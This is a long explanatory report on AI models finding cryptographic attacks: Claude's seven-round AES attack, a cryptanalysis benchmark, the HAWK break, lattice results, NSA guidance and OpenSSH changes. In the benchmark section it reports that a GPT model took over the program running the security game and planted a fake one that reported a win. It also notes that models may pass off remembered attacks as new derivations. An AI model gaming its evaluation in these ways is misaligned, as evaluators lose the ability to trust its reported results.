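The new attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which trades memory for time. The attacker works out in advance what the middle rounds of the cipher can do and stores the results in a huge table. After that, only some key bytes near the two ends remain to be guessed. Claude started from an attack of this kind that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013. In outline, both attacks have three steps:

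1. The attacker considers 256 inputs to the four middle rounds that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. One byte from each output gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable sequences, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that 25 bytes of internal state determine the whole sequence, so at most 2²⁰⁰ can occur. Later work shrank the table to 2⁸⁸ entries.
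2. The attacker obtains the encryptions of a great many chosen texts, guesses the key bytes that matter in the outer rounds, and uses the guess to undo those rounds.
3. This gives a sequence for the middle rounds, which the attacker looks up in the table. A wrong guess almost never produces a match.

The table is this small only because it covers a rare kind of text pair. The attacker needs an enormous number of texts to find one such pair, and even then succeeds only about 63% of the time.

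The 2013 attack requires guessing nine key bytes. For each candidate pair of texts, the attacker can rule out most values of eight of them, which leaves about 2¹⁶ combinations. The ninth byte can have any value, so it multiplies the work by 256.

Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir had removed a similar guess in 2010. They noticed that one unknown key byte changes only the order of the values in the sequence, so they stored how often each value occurs instead of the sequence itself. These counts are the same in any order, so the attacker doesn't need to guess that key byte.

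Claude found a fingerprint that also ignores the ninth byte. This is harder because the byte takes effect behind AES's substitution table, which changes the values themselves. But the substitution table follows an algebraic rule. It treats each byte as an element of a number system with 256 members, takes its reciprocal, and then applies a fixed linear map and adds a constant. Addition in this system is XOR, so adding two values that contain the same unknown key byte cancels it. After some rearranging, the attacker has

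g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

Here d comes from the table, g from the ciphertexts, and s is an unknown byte from inside the cipher. It is the same for the whole sequence, so it multiplies every d⁻¹ by the same factor and adds the same constant.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how to remove both the shift and the stretch. Multiplying 2, 5 and 11 by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 19 and 37. The gaps grow from 3 and 6 to 9 and 18, but the second gap is still twice the first. Taking gaps removes the effect of adding 4, and dividing one gap by another also removes the effect of multiplying by 3. Claude's fingerprint uses the same principle and combines all the values symmetrically, so their order doesn't matter either. Claude named the idea the Möbius Bridge, after Möbius transformations, which are functions built from reciprocals, stretches and shifts.

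The fingerprint cuts the number of passes through the attack's main loop by a factor of 256, from 2⁹⁶ to 2⁸⁸. But each pass has to compute the fingerprint, and the obvious method takes about 2¹⁹ operations, which would have made the attack slightly slower than the one from 2013. Claude therefore also found shortcuts for computing it, and a second fingerprint that is faster to compute. The running time falls from the equivalent of 2⁹⁹ encryptions to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴, depending on how one counts table lookups and other steps that are not encryptions.

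Nasr and Carlini also timed the main steps of both attacks on a processor. By that measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. It is about 115 times faster than a version of the 2013 attack that uses the same programming shortcuts, so those shortcuts account for part of the 360-fold gain.

### Why nobody can carry it out

The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts of 16 bytes each:

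2¹⁰⁵ × 2⁴ = 2¹⁰⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10³² bytes

That is 650 billion zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The victim would also have to encrypt all of it under one key, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ encryptions a second. Callas (2026) writes that this is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum" in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post to a cryptography mailing list.

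Claude's improvement leaves this requirement unchanged. It makes the calculation faster, but the data was already the largest cost.

An attacker can reduce the data needed by looking for many kinds of text pair at once, with a separate table for each kind. With 256 tables, the 2013 attack needs 1/256 as much data and 256 times as much memory, and takes the same time. CryptanalysisBench, the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, lists the figures for seven-round AES after this trade-off, citing a later paper by Derbez, so they differ from the figures that Anthropic compares its result with.

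| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | Chosen plaintexts | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, one table | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁰ |
| 2013, balanced | 2⁹⁷ | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁸ |
| Claude, one table | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ | about 2⁸⁹ |
| Claude, balanced | 2⁹⁶·¹ | 2⁹⁶·³ | 2⁹⁶·¹ |

Cryptanalysts often judge an attack by its largest resource requirement. By that measure, the right comparison is between the balanced versions, where the largest requirement falls from 2⁹⁹ to 2⁹⁶·³, a factor of about 6.5.

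The remaining three rounds are a large safety margin. The best attacks on five and six rounds take about 2¹⁶ and 2⁴⁰ steps, according to Fluri and colleagues, while seven rounds take around 2¹⁰⁰. Going from six rounds to seven multiplies the work by about 2⁶⁰, and Claude's discovery reduces that increase by a factor of less than 2¹⁰.

Aumasson suggests that the more significant finding may be that Mythos found no stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher. This is weak evidence that AES is secure, because the runs Anthropic describes against five, six and seven rounds lasted days, whereas human experts have studied the cipher for more than 25 years.

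### How Claude found the attack and people checked it

An Anthropic researcher built a software environment in which Claude could propose ideas, test them with experiments, and leave reports for later agents. Claude could also change parts of the environment.

The first runs failed because Claude kept concluding that nobody could improve on the known attacks, not because it refused on safety grounds. "There's nothing easy to find", it wrote about AES. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its setup to tell its agents to look for new ideas, and found some that helped attack six-round AES.

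The researcher next asked why Claude wasn't attacking seven rounds. Over the following three days, Claude received only three substantive messages, none of which contained any mathematics. In them, the researcher told it to stop searching for simple attacks, turned down its proposal to switch to another cipher, and encouraged it to keep looking for hard findings.

Claude came up with the Möbius Bridge after three days and needed a few more to develop the complete attack. By then it had produced about a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The work cost roughly $100,000.

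Anthropic (2026) also released a record of the run that produced the key idea. In it, Claude reviews earlier agents' findings, proposes and rejects several transformations, finds the one that works, and tests it. The record includes every action, but Claude rewrote the text for clarity and summarized the programs and their output.

Anthropic describes the discovery as almost entirely autonomous, which is fair for the mathematics. But people chose the cipher and the number of rounds, and overruled Claude when it favored an easier target. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) adds that Claude did not decide by itself to study AES or to publish a result.

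Human cryptographers were close to the same idea. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to a preprint archive on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. They also exploit the reciprocal in the substitution table and reduce the time and memory of the same 2013 attack. They write that the usefulness of this property for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". They had probably started this work before the announcement, since a paper like this takes more than a day to write.

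Checking Claude's attack took much longer than finding it. Nasr and Carlini, who are not experts in cryptography, spent nearly a month and several hundred hours on it. They could not simply run the attack, so they tested its parts and some smaller versions:

- They proved that a correct key guess always produces a matching fingerprint, apart from rare special cases that the attack handles separately.
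- They took one random key and tried all 2³² values of four of its bytes. Only the correct value matched.
- They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. Trying every key would have been easier, so this was purely a test of correctness.
- They ran it on seven rounds of real AES-128 with two shortcuts. They built only the one table entry that mattered, and they used the key to find a suitable pair of texts. The attack recovered all 50 keys.

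A computer-checked proof also shows that the full fingerprint almost never matches random data by accident. But the attack stores only the first 13 bytes of the fingerprint, and the proof doesn't cover this shortened form. The researchers rely on measurements for the shortened form and for the assumption that wrong guesses yield random-looking data. They designed the experiments, had a language model run them, and published the code.

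Several researchers who developed the earlier attacks, including Derbez, Dunkelman and Shamir, commented on a draft. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have finished the paper ten times faster if a computer could check attacks like this automatically.

### Attacks that a computer can run

Some of Claude's other attacks are easier to trust because they finish in a reasonable time. Anthropic reported one on LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts. Claude's attack recovers a 13-round key from fewer than 2³⁰ texts, or about 17 gigabytes. It runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic's announcement elsewhere gives the time as a few hours. Anyone can check the attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether it finds that key.

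Claude also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that AES won. The previously published attack required more than 2⁷⁰ pairs of texts and 2⁹⁰ decryptions. Neither the Serpent attack nor the LEA attack affects the full cipher. When Anthropic announced the results, it was still working out some details of the LEA attack, such as why some keys are harder to recover. It also reported improving attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. The announcement also included an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

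Newer work on AES has concentrated on versions with even fewer rounds. *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, September 2026) recovers the key of four-round AES from three chosen plaintexts in 2⁴⁰ steps, or from four (64 bytes) in less than 2³⁴. The abstract also describes a five-round attack using ten plaintexts, and doesn't mention any use of AI.

On 2 December, Meta announced a result on AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from the AES round. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that researchers spent several weeks working with advanced AI models and extended a statistical test to four rounds, twice as many as before. The test needs only 65,536 encryptions. It looks for patterns that random data would lack, and finding them is a weaker result than recovering a key. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

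### How models do across 191 schemes

A single discovery, after a long search on one cipher, gives little idea of how good models are at cryptanalysis in general. Early attempts to measure this were not very informative. In 2025, Maskey and colleagues asked language models to decrypt texts from simple ciphers and from modern ones, including AES. But AES ciphertext looks random to anyone without the key, so the best human cryptographers would fail the AES test too, and a model could get much better at cryptanalysis and still score zero on it. AICrypto, another 2025 benchmark, included hacking puzzles with planted weaknesses. The puzzles tested whether models could find and exploit those weaknesses, so we can learn little from the results about the strength of a sound cipher.

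Fluri and colleagues built CryptanalysisBench from real schemes in which nobody had planted a flaw. Three of its eight authors work at Anthropic. Most of its 191 tasks come from four NIST competitions, and they cover block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated encryption and several kinds of public-key scheme. The benchmark has three groups:

- 49 schemes have a known practical break.
- 142 schemes have no known practical break, with a few exceptions where the known attack is too slow for the test. Models attack them at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. For AES, these have four, five and six rounds.
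- The challenge set consists of seven well-known ciphers from among the 142, including AES and ChaCha. Each has as many rounds as the best published attack can handle in theory, but running that attack would take more than 2⁶⁰ steps.

Agents have two hours to develop an attack script, which then has another two hours to win its security game. In games where blind guessing would win half the rounds, the script must win at least 17 of 20. Guessing would do that about once in 800 attempts.

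The program that runs the game also has to withstand attack. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over that program and set up a fake one that reported a win, which the benchmark accepted.

The researchers tested five models and counted a scheme as broken if a model succeeded in at least one of two runs:

| Model | Schemes with a known practical break | Other schemes at full strength | Other schemes broken in any version |
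|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% | 24 |

Progress has been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, broke nine of the 49 schemes with known breaks, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 broke none.

The percentages for full-strength schemes correspond to between 6 and 12 broken schemes per model, or 14 different schemes in all. Most of these successes are weak evidence about the underlying cryptography. Ten of the 14 schemes were broken because of bugs in the code their designers had submitted, such as a pointer error that skips parts of a message. Another two had specifications that allowed an insecure program. Only SpoC and KINDI had a flaw in their design, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

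SpoC encrypts data and protects it against tampering. If a message and its accompanying data are both empty, one version of SpoC skips a scrambling step at the start. An attacker can work out the cipher's entire internal state by requesting encryptions of an empty message and a one-block message. Each scrambling step is reversible, so the attacker can run it backward to recover the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, with the same two queries.

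KINDI lets two parties agree on a secret key. Such schemes usually re-encrypt the decrypted result to check that nobody altered the ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and offered a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 showed that the proof is wrong. Some small changes to a ciphertext leave the resulting key the same, and an attacker who observes which ones do can recover the private key.

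Neither scheme won its competition, so these discoveries matter mainly as evidence of what models can do. No model broke full AES. The models did break reduced versions of AES and similar ciphers, but with textbook methods that the ciphers' designers don't expect to work against all the rounds. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) calls the results early but "definitely something to watch".

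### Remembering an attack or finding one

Every scheme with a known break has a published attack that a model may have seen in training. Fluri and colleagues prohibited agents from looking up the schemes online and found no violations in the logs. They also examined how the models arrived at each successful attack to see whether they were relying on memory.

Some models clearly recognized their targets. When given FEAL-4, a cipher from the 1980s, the Claude models named the classic attack almost immediately. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not mention that attack. They translated the cipher into equations and used a general-purpose solver to find the key. Sonnet 5 recognized the cipher but still used a solver.

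Readers can't determine from the logs whether a model derived an attack or remembered it, because the models had instructions to work from first principles. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks on the scheme existed but that it shouldn't rely on them. A model with such instructions may present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

A better test used an efficient attack on AIMer, a signature scheme from a South Korean competition. Researchers published the attack in May 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. It works if someone uses the same secret with many different public values, and it is harder with fewer values. The published method can succeed with 11 values in about 33 hours.

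Six models tried it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded when they could request unlimited values. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 values and with 25, using a trick that isn't in the published paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, or rediscovered the paper's main method. The models could therefore devise a working attack that they had not seen, but not one as good as the experts'. Their results were also erratic, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 failed the easiest version.

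Fluri and colleagues also gave three models the published attacks on the 49 broken schemes. Opus 4.8 then broke 45 schemes, up from 36, often because it found an easier way to win the game in the paper. Sonnet 5 broke three more schemes and Mythos 5 only two more. The papers can't account for all of the improvement, because the agent never opened them in nearly half of the successful cases.

Not knowing the right attack was seldom the main obstacle for the strongest model, Mythos 5. Without any papers, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes when it had 16 hours instead of two, including SIKE after almost nine hours. It also solved 57 tasks it had previously failed in the group without known practical breaks. In about 49 of them, it had found the weakness in the two-hour run but ran out of time to turn it into a working attack.

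## Can AI models break the public-key mathematics that SSH relies on?

AI models have found more serious weaknesses in public-key cryptography than in AES. In July 2026, a model broke a small version of a proposed signature scheme. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found mathematical flaws in cryptography already in use. Nobody has published a practical attack on the public-key methods that current versions of SSH use by default. But the companies haven't named the flawed methods, so outsiders can't rule out that SSH uses some of them.

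### The problems an attacker has to solve

Each public-key method depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. SSH software supports several:

| Method | Use in SSH | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Identity keys | Split a huge number into its prime factors |
| Classic Diffie–Hellman | Key agreement | Find the secret exponent x from gˣ mod p |
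| Elliptic curves | Key agreement and identity keys | Find how many times someone added a point to itself |
| ML-KEM | Key agreement | Solve equations that contain small errors |
| ML-DSA | Identity keys | Solve a similar problem with errors, or forge a signature directly |

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes a little longer. If the product has 600 digits, nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

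Elliptic-curve methods use points on a curve, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all numbers reduced mod 17, adding the point (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), and adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6). The private key is the number of copies of the starting point that are added together, and the public key is the resulting point. The best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on ordinary computers. A 384-bit curve such as P-384 raises that to about 2¹⁹². The most common 256-bit curves are P-256 and Curve25519. SSH uses Curve25519 for key agreement under the name X25519, and a closely related curve for signatures under the name Ed25519.

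A large quantum computer could solve all of these problems except the last two. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST's post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures, and they rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker faces equations like these, where s and t are secret and each right-hand side may be off by one:

2s + 7t ≈ 8 (mod 17)
5s + 3t ≈ 12 (mod 17)

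The secret here is s = 3 and t = 5, which gives exact values of 7 and 13. Without the errors, school algebra would find the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, the small errors grow during the algebra until they hide the answer. Recovering the secret then means finding the grid point closest to a given position.

The standards use structured lattices to save space. One list of 256 random numbers supplies the coefficients for 256 equations, because each equation reuses the list in a shifted order. An unstructured lattice needs fresh numbers for every equation, so its keys are much larger, but it gives an attacker no pattern to exploit.

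An attacker who breaks the key agreement can work out the AES key from the public values in a recorded session, even if AES is sound. Switching to a better method later doesn't protect old sessions, because whoever recorded today's traffic will still have a copy (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

An attacker who breaks the identity keys can pose as a server or log in as a user from then on, but can't decrypt past sessions.

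### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signature schemes and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which is to find a way to turn one lattice into another. In two dimensions, this is like working out how someone has secretly rotated a sheet of graph paper. The public key describes the rotated grid, and the private key lets its holder line that grid up with the original. The rotation is easy to see in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions an attacker has to search for it.

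Some movements, such as a quarter turn of graph paper, leave a grid looking the same. Mathematicians call them automorphisms. Earlier research had shown that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of automorphism in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether one could feasibly be found until Claude Mythos Preview found one.

The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. Anthropic's code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). If each step took equally long, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years to complete 2⁶⁴ steps.

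HAWK-256 exists as a challenge for cryptanalysts, and breaking the larger versions remains infeasible. The new attack is faster than earlier ones, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with key size. Even so, HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its former security, and small keys were one of its main attractions. Its designers withdrew it from the competition.

Anthropic reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several Claude agents worked together in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers. Two of them investigated the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, the second found a way to exploit it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. Their human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised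 them on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Unlike the seven-round AES attack, the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. It doesn't directly affect SSH, which doesn't use HAWK, and the symmetry is specific to that scheme. But it shows that a model can find a structural flaw in public-key mathematics that specialists had missed.

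### The lattice papers of November 2026

In the second half of November, rumors spread that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. Some social media posts falsely claimed that it had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the result "very significant" but said it did not concern RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers, all about lattices.

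One of them matters for SSH because it concerns the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. An internal research version of Claude proved that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.

Cryptographers had assumed that the cost of such an attack would grow exponentially with n, the size of each structured component. If the number of components is fixed, the cost of the new attack is about n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows far more slowly. The following table compares the two kinds of growth. The factor of 20 is invented for illustration, and so are the resulting costs:

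| n | Exponential cost, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial cost, n^(20 log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack scales better as n grows, so it is more efficient for large n, but it is much less efficient for small n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use a small n, fixed at 256. Their stronger versions add more components instead of making each one larger, so n never reaches the sizes at which the new attack would be more efficient.

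Outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group saw the papers in advance. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA and under assumptions that favor the attacker. By comparison, trying every AES-256 key on an ordinary computer would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Older attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA need far fewer operations than the new one, but they are also far beyond practical reach.

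Martin writes that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The review group says more specifically that they strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't use. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. The group treats this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, though its strength depends on how thoroughly the models were used to search for attacks. The group urges AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each.

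The group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time.

All this has lowered long-term confidence in structured lattices, as Anthropic acknowledges. The review group expects people to improve the quantum attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

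In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organizations that already use these standards to do nothing for now. He thinks a mistake made while rushing to replace keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data than the new attack is.

Since version 10.0, OpenSSH's default key agreement has combined two schemes based on different mathematics, ML-KEM and X25519, and an attacker has to break both to recover a session's keys. But a large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the session. A much better quantum attack on ML-KEM would therefore threaten even the hybrid sessions that someone records today.

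### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own systems, said that AI companies had disclosed a different set of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. None of the agencies named the systems.

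Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries.

According to the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries independently, while testing models they had not released. The flaws affect some of the methods that secure internet traffic. They lie in the mathematics itself and were there from the start, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and they are unrelated to the November lattice papers. The companies also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

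The statement doesn't name any algorithm, give the cost of an attack, or specify whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. It also doesn't specify whether the two companies found the same weakness. An attack would pose no immediate threat if it needed a quantum computer, or if it ran on ordinary machines but at enormous expense.

#### What the findings might mean for AES and SSH

AES is probably unaffected, but this is an inference because the joint statement doesn't mention AES. The companies and the government recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces public-key methods and leaves AES in place, so the move wouldn't fix a flaw in AES.

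The implications for SSH are harder to judge. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His main evidence is the NSA technical advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature family that includes Ed25519, and a group of methods that mostly use curves of about 256-bit strength. RSA isn't on the list, and the advisory accepts 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary solutions.

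Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers. He argues that a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress on quantum computers, and the government reported none.

Hurst draws a weaker conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin add that none of the listed algorithms had been approved for national security systems and that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken.

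The list loses most of its value as evidence if, as Hurst objects, the NSA could have copied it from its existing rules. That objection does less to weaken another of Valsorda's points. The NSA had long discouraged hybrid key exchange but now allows it, which he takes as a sign that the agency wants people to move as fast as possible. But we can't tell from that urgency which algorithm prompted it. The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with X25519, one of the methods he suspects, and would stay secure even if X25519 were broken, as long as ML-KEM wasn't.

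The joint statement came out after both men had written. It settles one question that Hurst had left open, whether the lattice papers had prompted the government's warning, but doesn't say whether Valsorda is right about the curves. If he is, the consequences for SSH would be as follows:

- An attacker who could afford the attack could decrypt recorded sessions that used X25519 or P-256 alone.
- Sessions that used the hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519 would stay private.
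- An attacker could forge signatures by Ed25519 keys, and so impersonate servers or log in as users.
- Files and disks encrypted with AES would stay protected, unless someone had used one of the weak curves to protect the AES key.

These are inferences from a suspicion that neither the companies nor the government has confirmed.

The new findings give no new reason to believe the RSA rumor. The joint statement doesn't name RSA or rule out a weakness in it. But the NSA knows what the companies found and still accepts RSA as a temporary solution, which suggests it doesn't consider RSA badly broken. Valsorda warns against relying on RSA for long, since attacks may improve and quantum computers would break it anyway.

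### What the NSA asks organizations to do

The NSA advises owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, such as networks for classified information, to start with an inventory of their public-key algorithms, signatures and firmware checks, then assess the risks and decide what to replace first. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, needs special attention because a device may carry a fixed public key for checking updates. If nobody can change that key, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

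The advisory allows hybrids for key agreement where an organization needs them. The goal for signatures is ML-DSA. An organization that can't switch yet should use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for its root certificates, which vouch for all its others. It may need 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment.

Most of this work was already under way. In October, NIST published its own plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Reports differ on the deadline for other federal agencies. Otto writes that an executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but must switch key agreement by 2030 and signatures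 by 2031 in their most important systems.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept the timetable it published in 2025, under which organizations with sensitive data or critical systems should finish their most important work by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Hurst suspects that the NSA is acting urgently because AI is getting better at mathematics and government systems take a long time to change. He gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book. US agencies were supposed to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly 17 years later NIST still found federal domains without signatures.

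### What OpenSSH changed

OpenSSH's developers changed how the software handles identity keys within two days of the NSA's announcement. rueda (2026), in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)*, reproduces their notes on three changes:

- On 3 December, they made P-384 the default type for new keys. The previous default was Ed25519, as Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026) explains.
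- The same day, they changed the order in which OpenSSH prefers signature methods. A hybrid of ML-DSA-44 and Ed25519 now comes first, followed by P-384.
- On 4 December, they added a stronger hybrid of ML-DSA-87 and P-384, which is off by default.

The first two changes fit Valsorda's suspicion about 256-bit curves, since they move new keys to a larger curve and end the reliance on Ed25519 alone. But the developers give no reason in their notes, and one of them, Damien Miller, wrote publicly of "whatever motivated the NSA/Anthropic statements", which suggests that he didn't know the details. The developers would also have chosen the same curve by following the NSA's public list.

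The new default for keys, P-384, doesn't protect against quantum computers because it is still an elliptic curve. The hybrids do protect against them as long as ML-DSA remains unbroken, because an attacker has to break both parts of a hybrid signature to forge it. OpenSSH's developers may have chosen P-384 as the default because far more existing servers accept it, but that is also a guess.

As of 6 December, the changes were in the development version of OpenSSH but not yet in a stable release. They don't replace existing keys. Valsorda advises users to update to OpenSSH 10.6, which already supports the first hybrid, and to create new keys of that type.

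Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains trusted. A server that accepts a user's new hybrid key but keeps the old Ed25519 key on its list would still admit anyone who could forge that key's signatures. Similarly, a client that still trusts a server's old host key would accept an impostor who could forge signatures from that key.

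## Can agents defeat SSH without breaking its encryption?

An attacker can usually get into an SSH server without breaking a cipher or forging a signature. A software bug, a stolen private key, a guessed password or a careless setting can give the same access with much less work. AI agents have succeeded in practice with some of these methods. In 2026 they found flaws in widely used cryptographic libraries and in OpenSSH, and took over whole simulated networks. But people found the most important flaws known so far in the SSH protocol itself.

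### Flaws in the protocol

Terrapin is the clearest recent example of a protocol flaw. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk showed in *Terrapin Attack* (2023) that an attacker who controls the network between two computers can delete packets from the start of an encrypted SSH session without either side noticing. The attacker doesn't learn the keys and can't read the traffic.

SSH's designers meant to prevent such deletions by numbering the packets. Each computer counts the packets it sends and receives but never transmits the count. The check value on an encrypted packet depends on the sender's count, so if a packet goes missing, the receiver's count is wrong and the check fails.

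The weakness is that the counting starts before the encryption does. During that early phase, an attacker can insert an optional message that the client ignores but still counts. The server's signature doesn't cover such messages, so the client has no way to detect the insertion. Its count is now one too high, and deleting one encrypted packet brings the two counts back into line:

| Event | Packets the server has sent | Packets the client has counted |
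|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2 | 2 |
| The attacker inserts a message | 2 | 3 |
| The server sends its last unencrypted message | 3 | 4 |
| The server sends an encrypted packet, which the attacker deletes | 4 | 4 |

The next packet passes the check, and the session continues as if nothing had happened.

The first encrypted packet often lists optional features the server supports. An attacker who deletes it can push the client toward older signature methods or switch off a protection against guessing keystrokes from their timing. Bäumer and colleagues found a worse consequence in AsyncSSH, an SSH library for Python. An attacker with an account on the same server could make a victim log in to a session the attacker controlled. That attack also needed a programming mistake in AsyncSSH.

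Terrapin works best against ChaCha20-Poly1305 and doesn't work against AES-GCM, which in SSH uses a separate counter that the attacker can't shift. In an internet-wide scan, Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable encryption mode. The flaw has a moderate severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

Experts had published proofs that SSH's encrypted channel was secure, including in some of the vulnerable modes, but the proofs wrongly assumed that both counters are at zero when encryption begins. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) analyzes eight encryption modes with a security game in which the attacker can set the counters. Only AES-GCM withstood all three kinds of attacker in the analysis, including a chosen-plaintext attacker.

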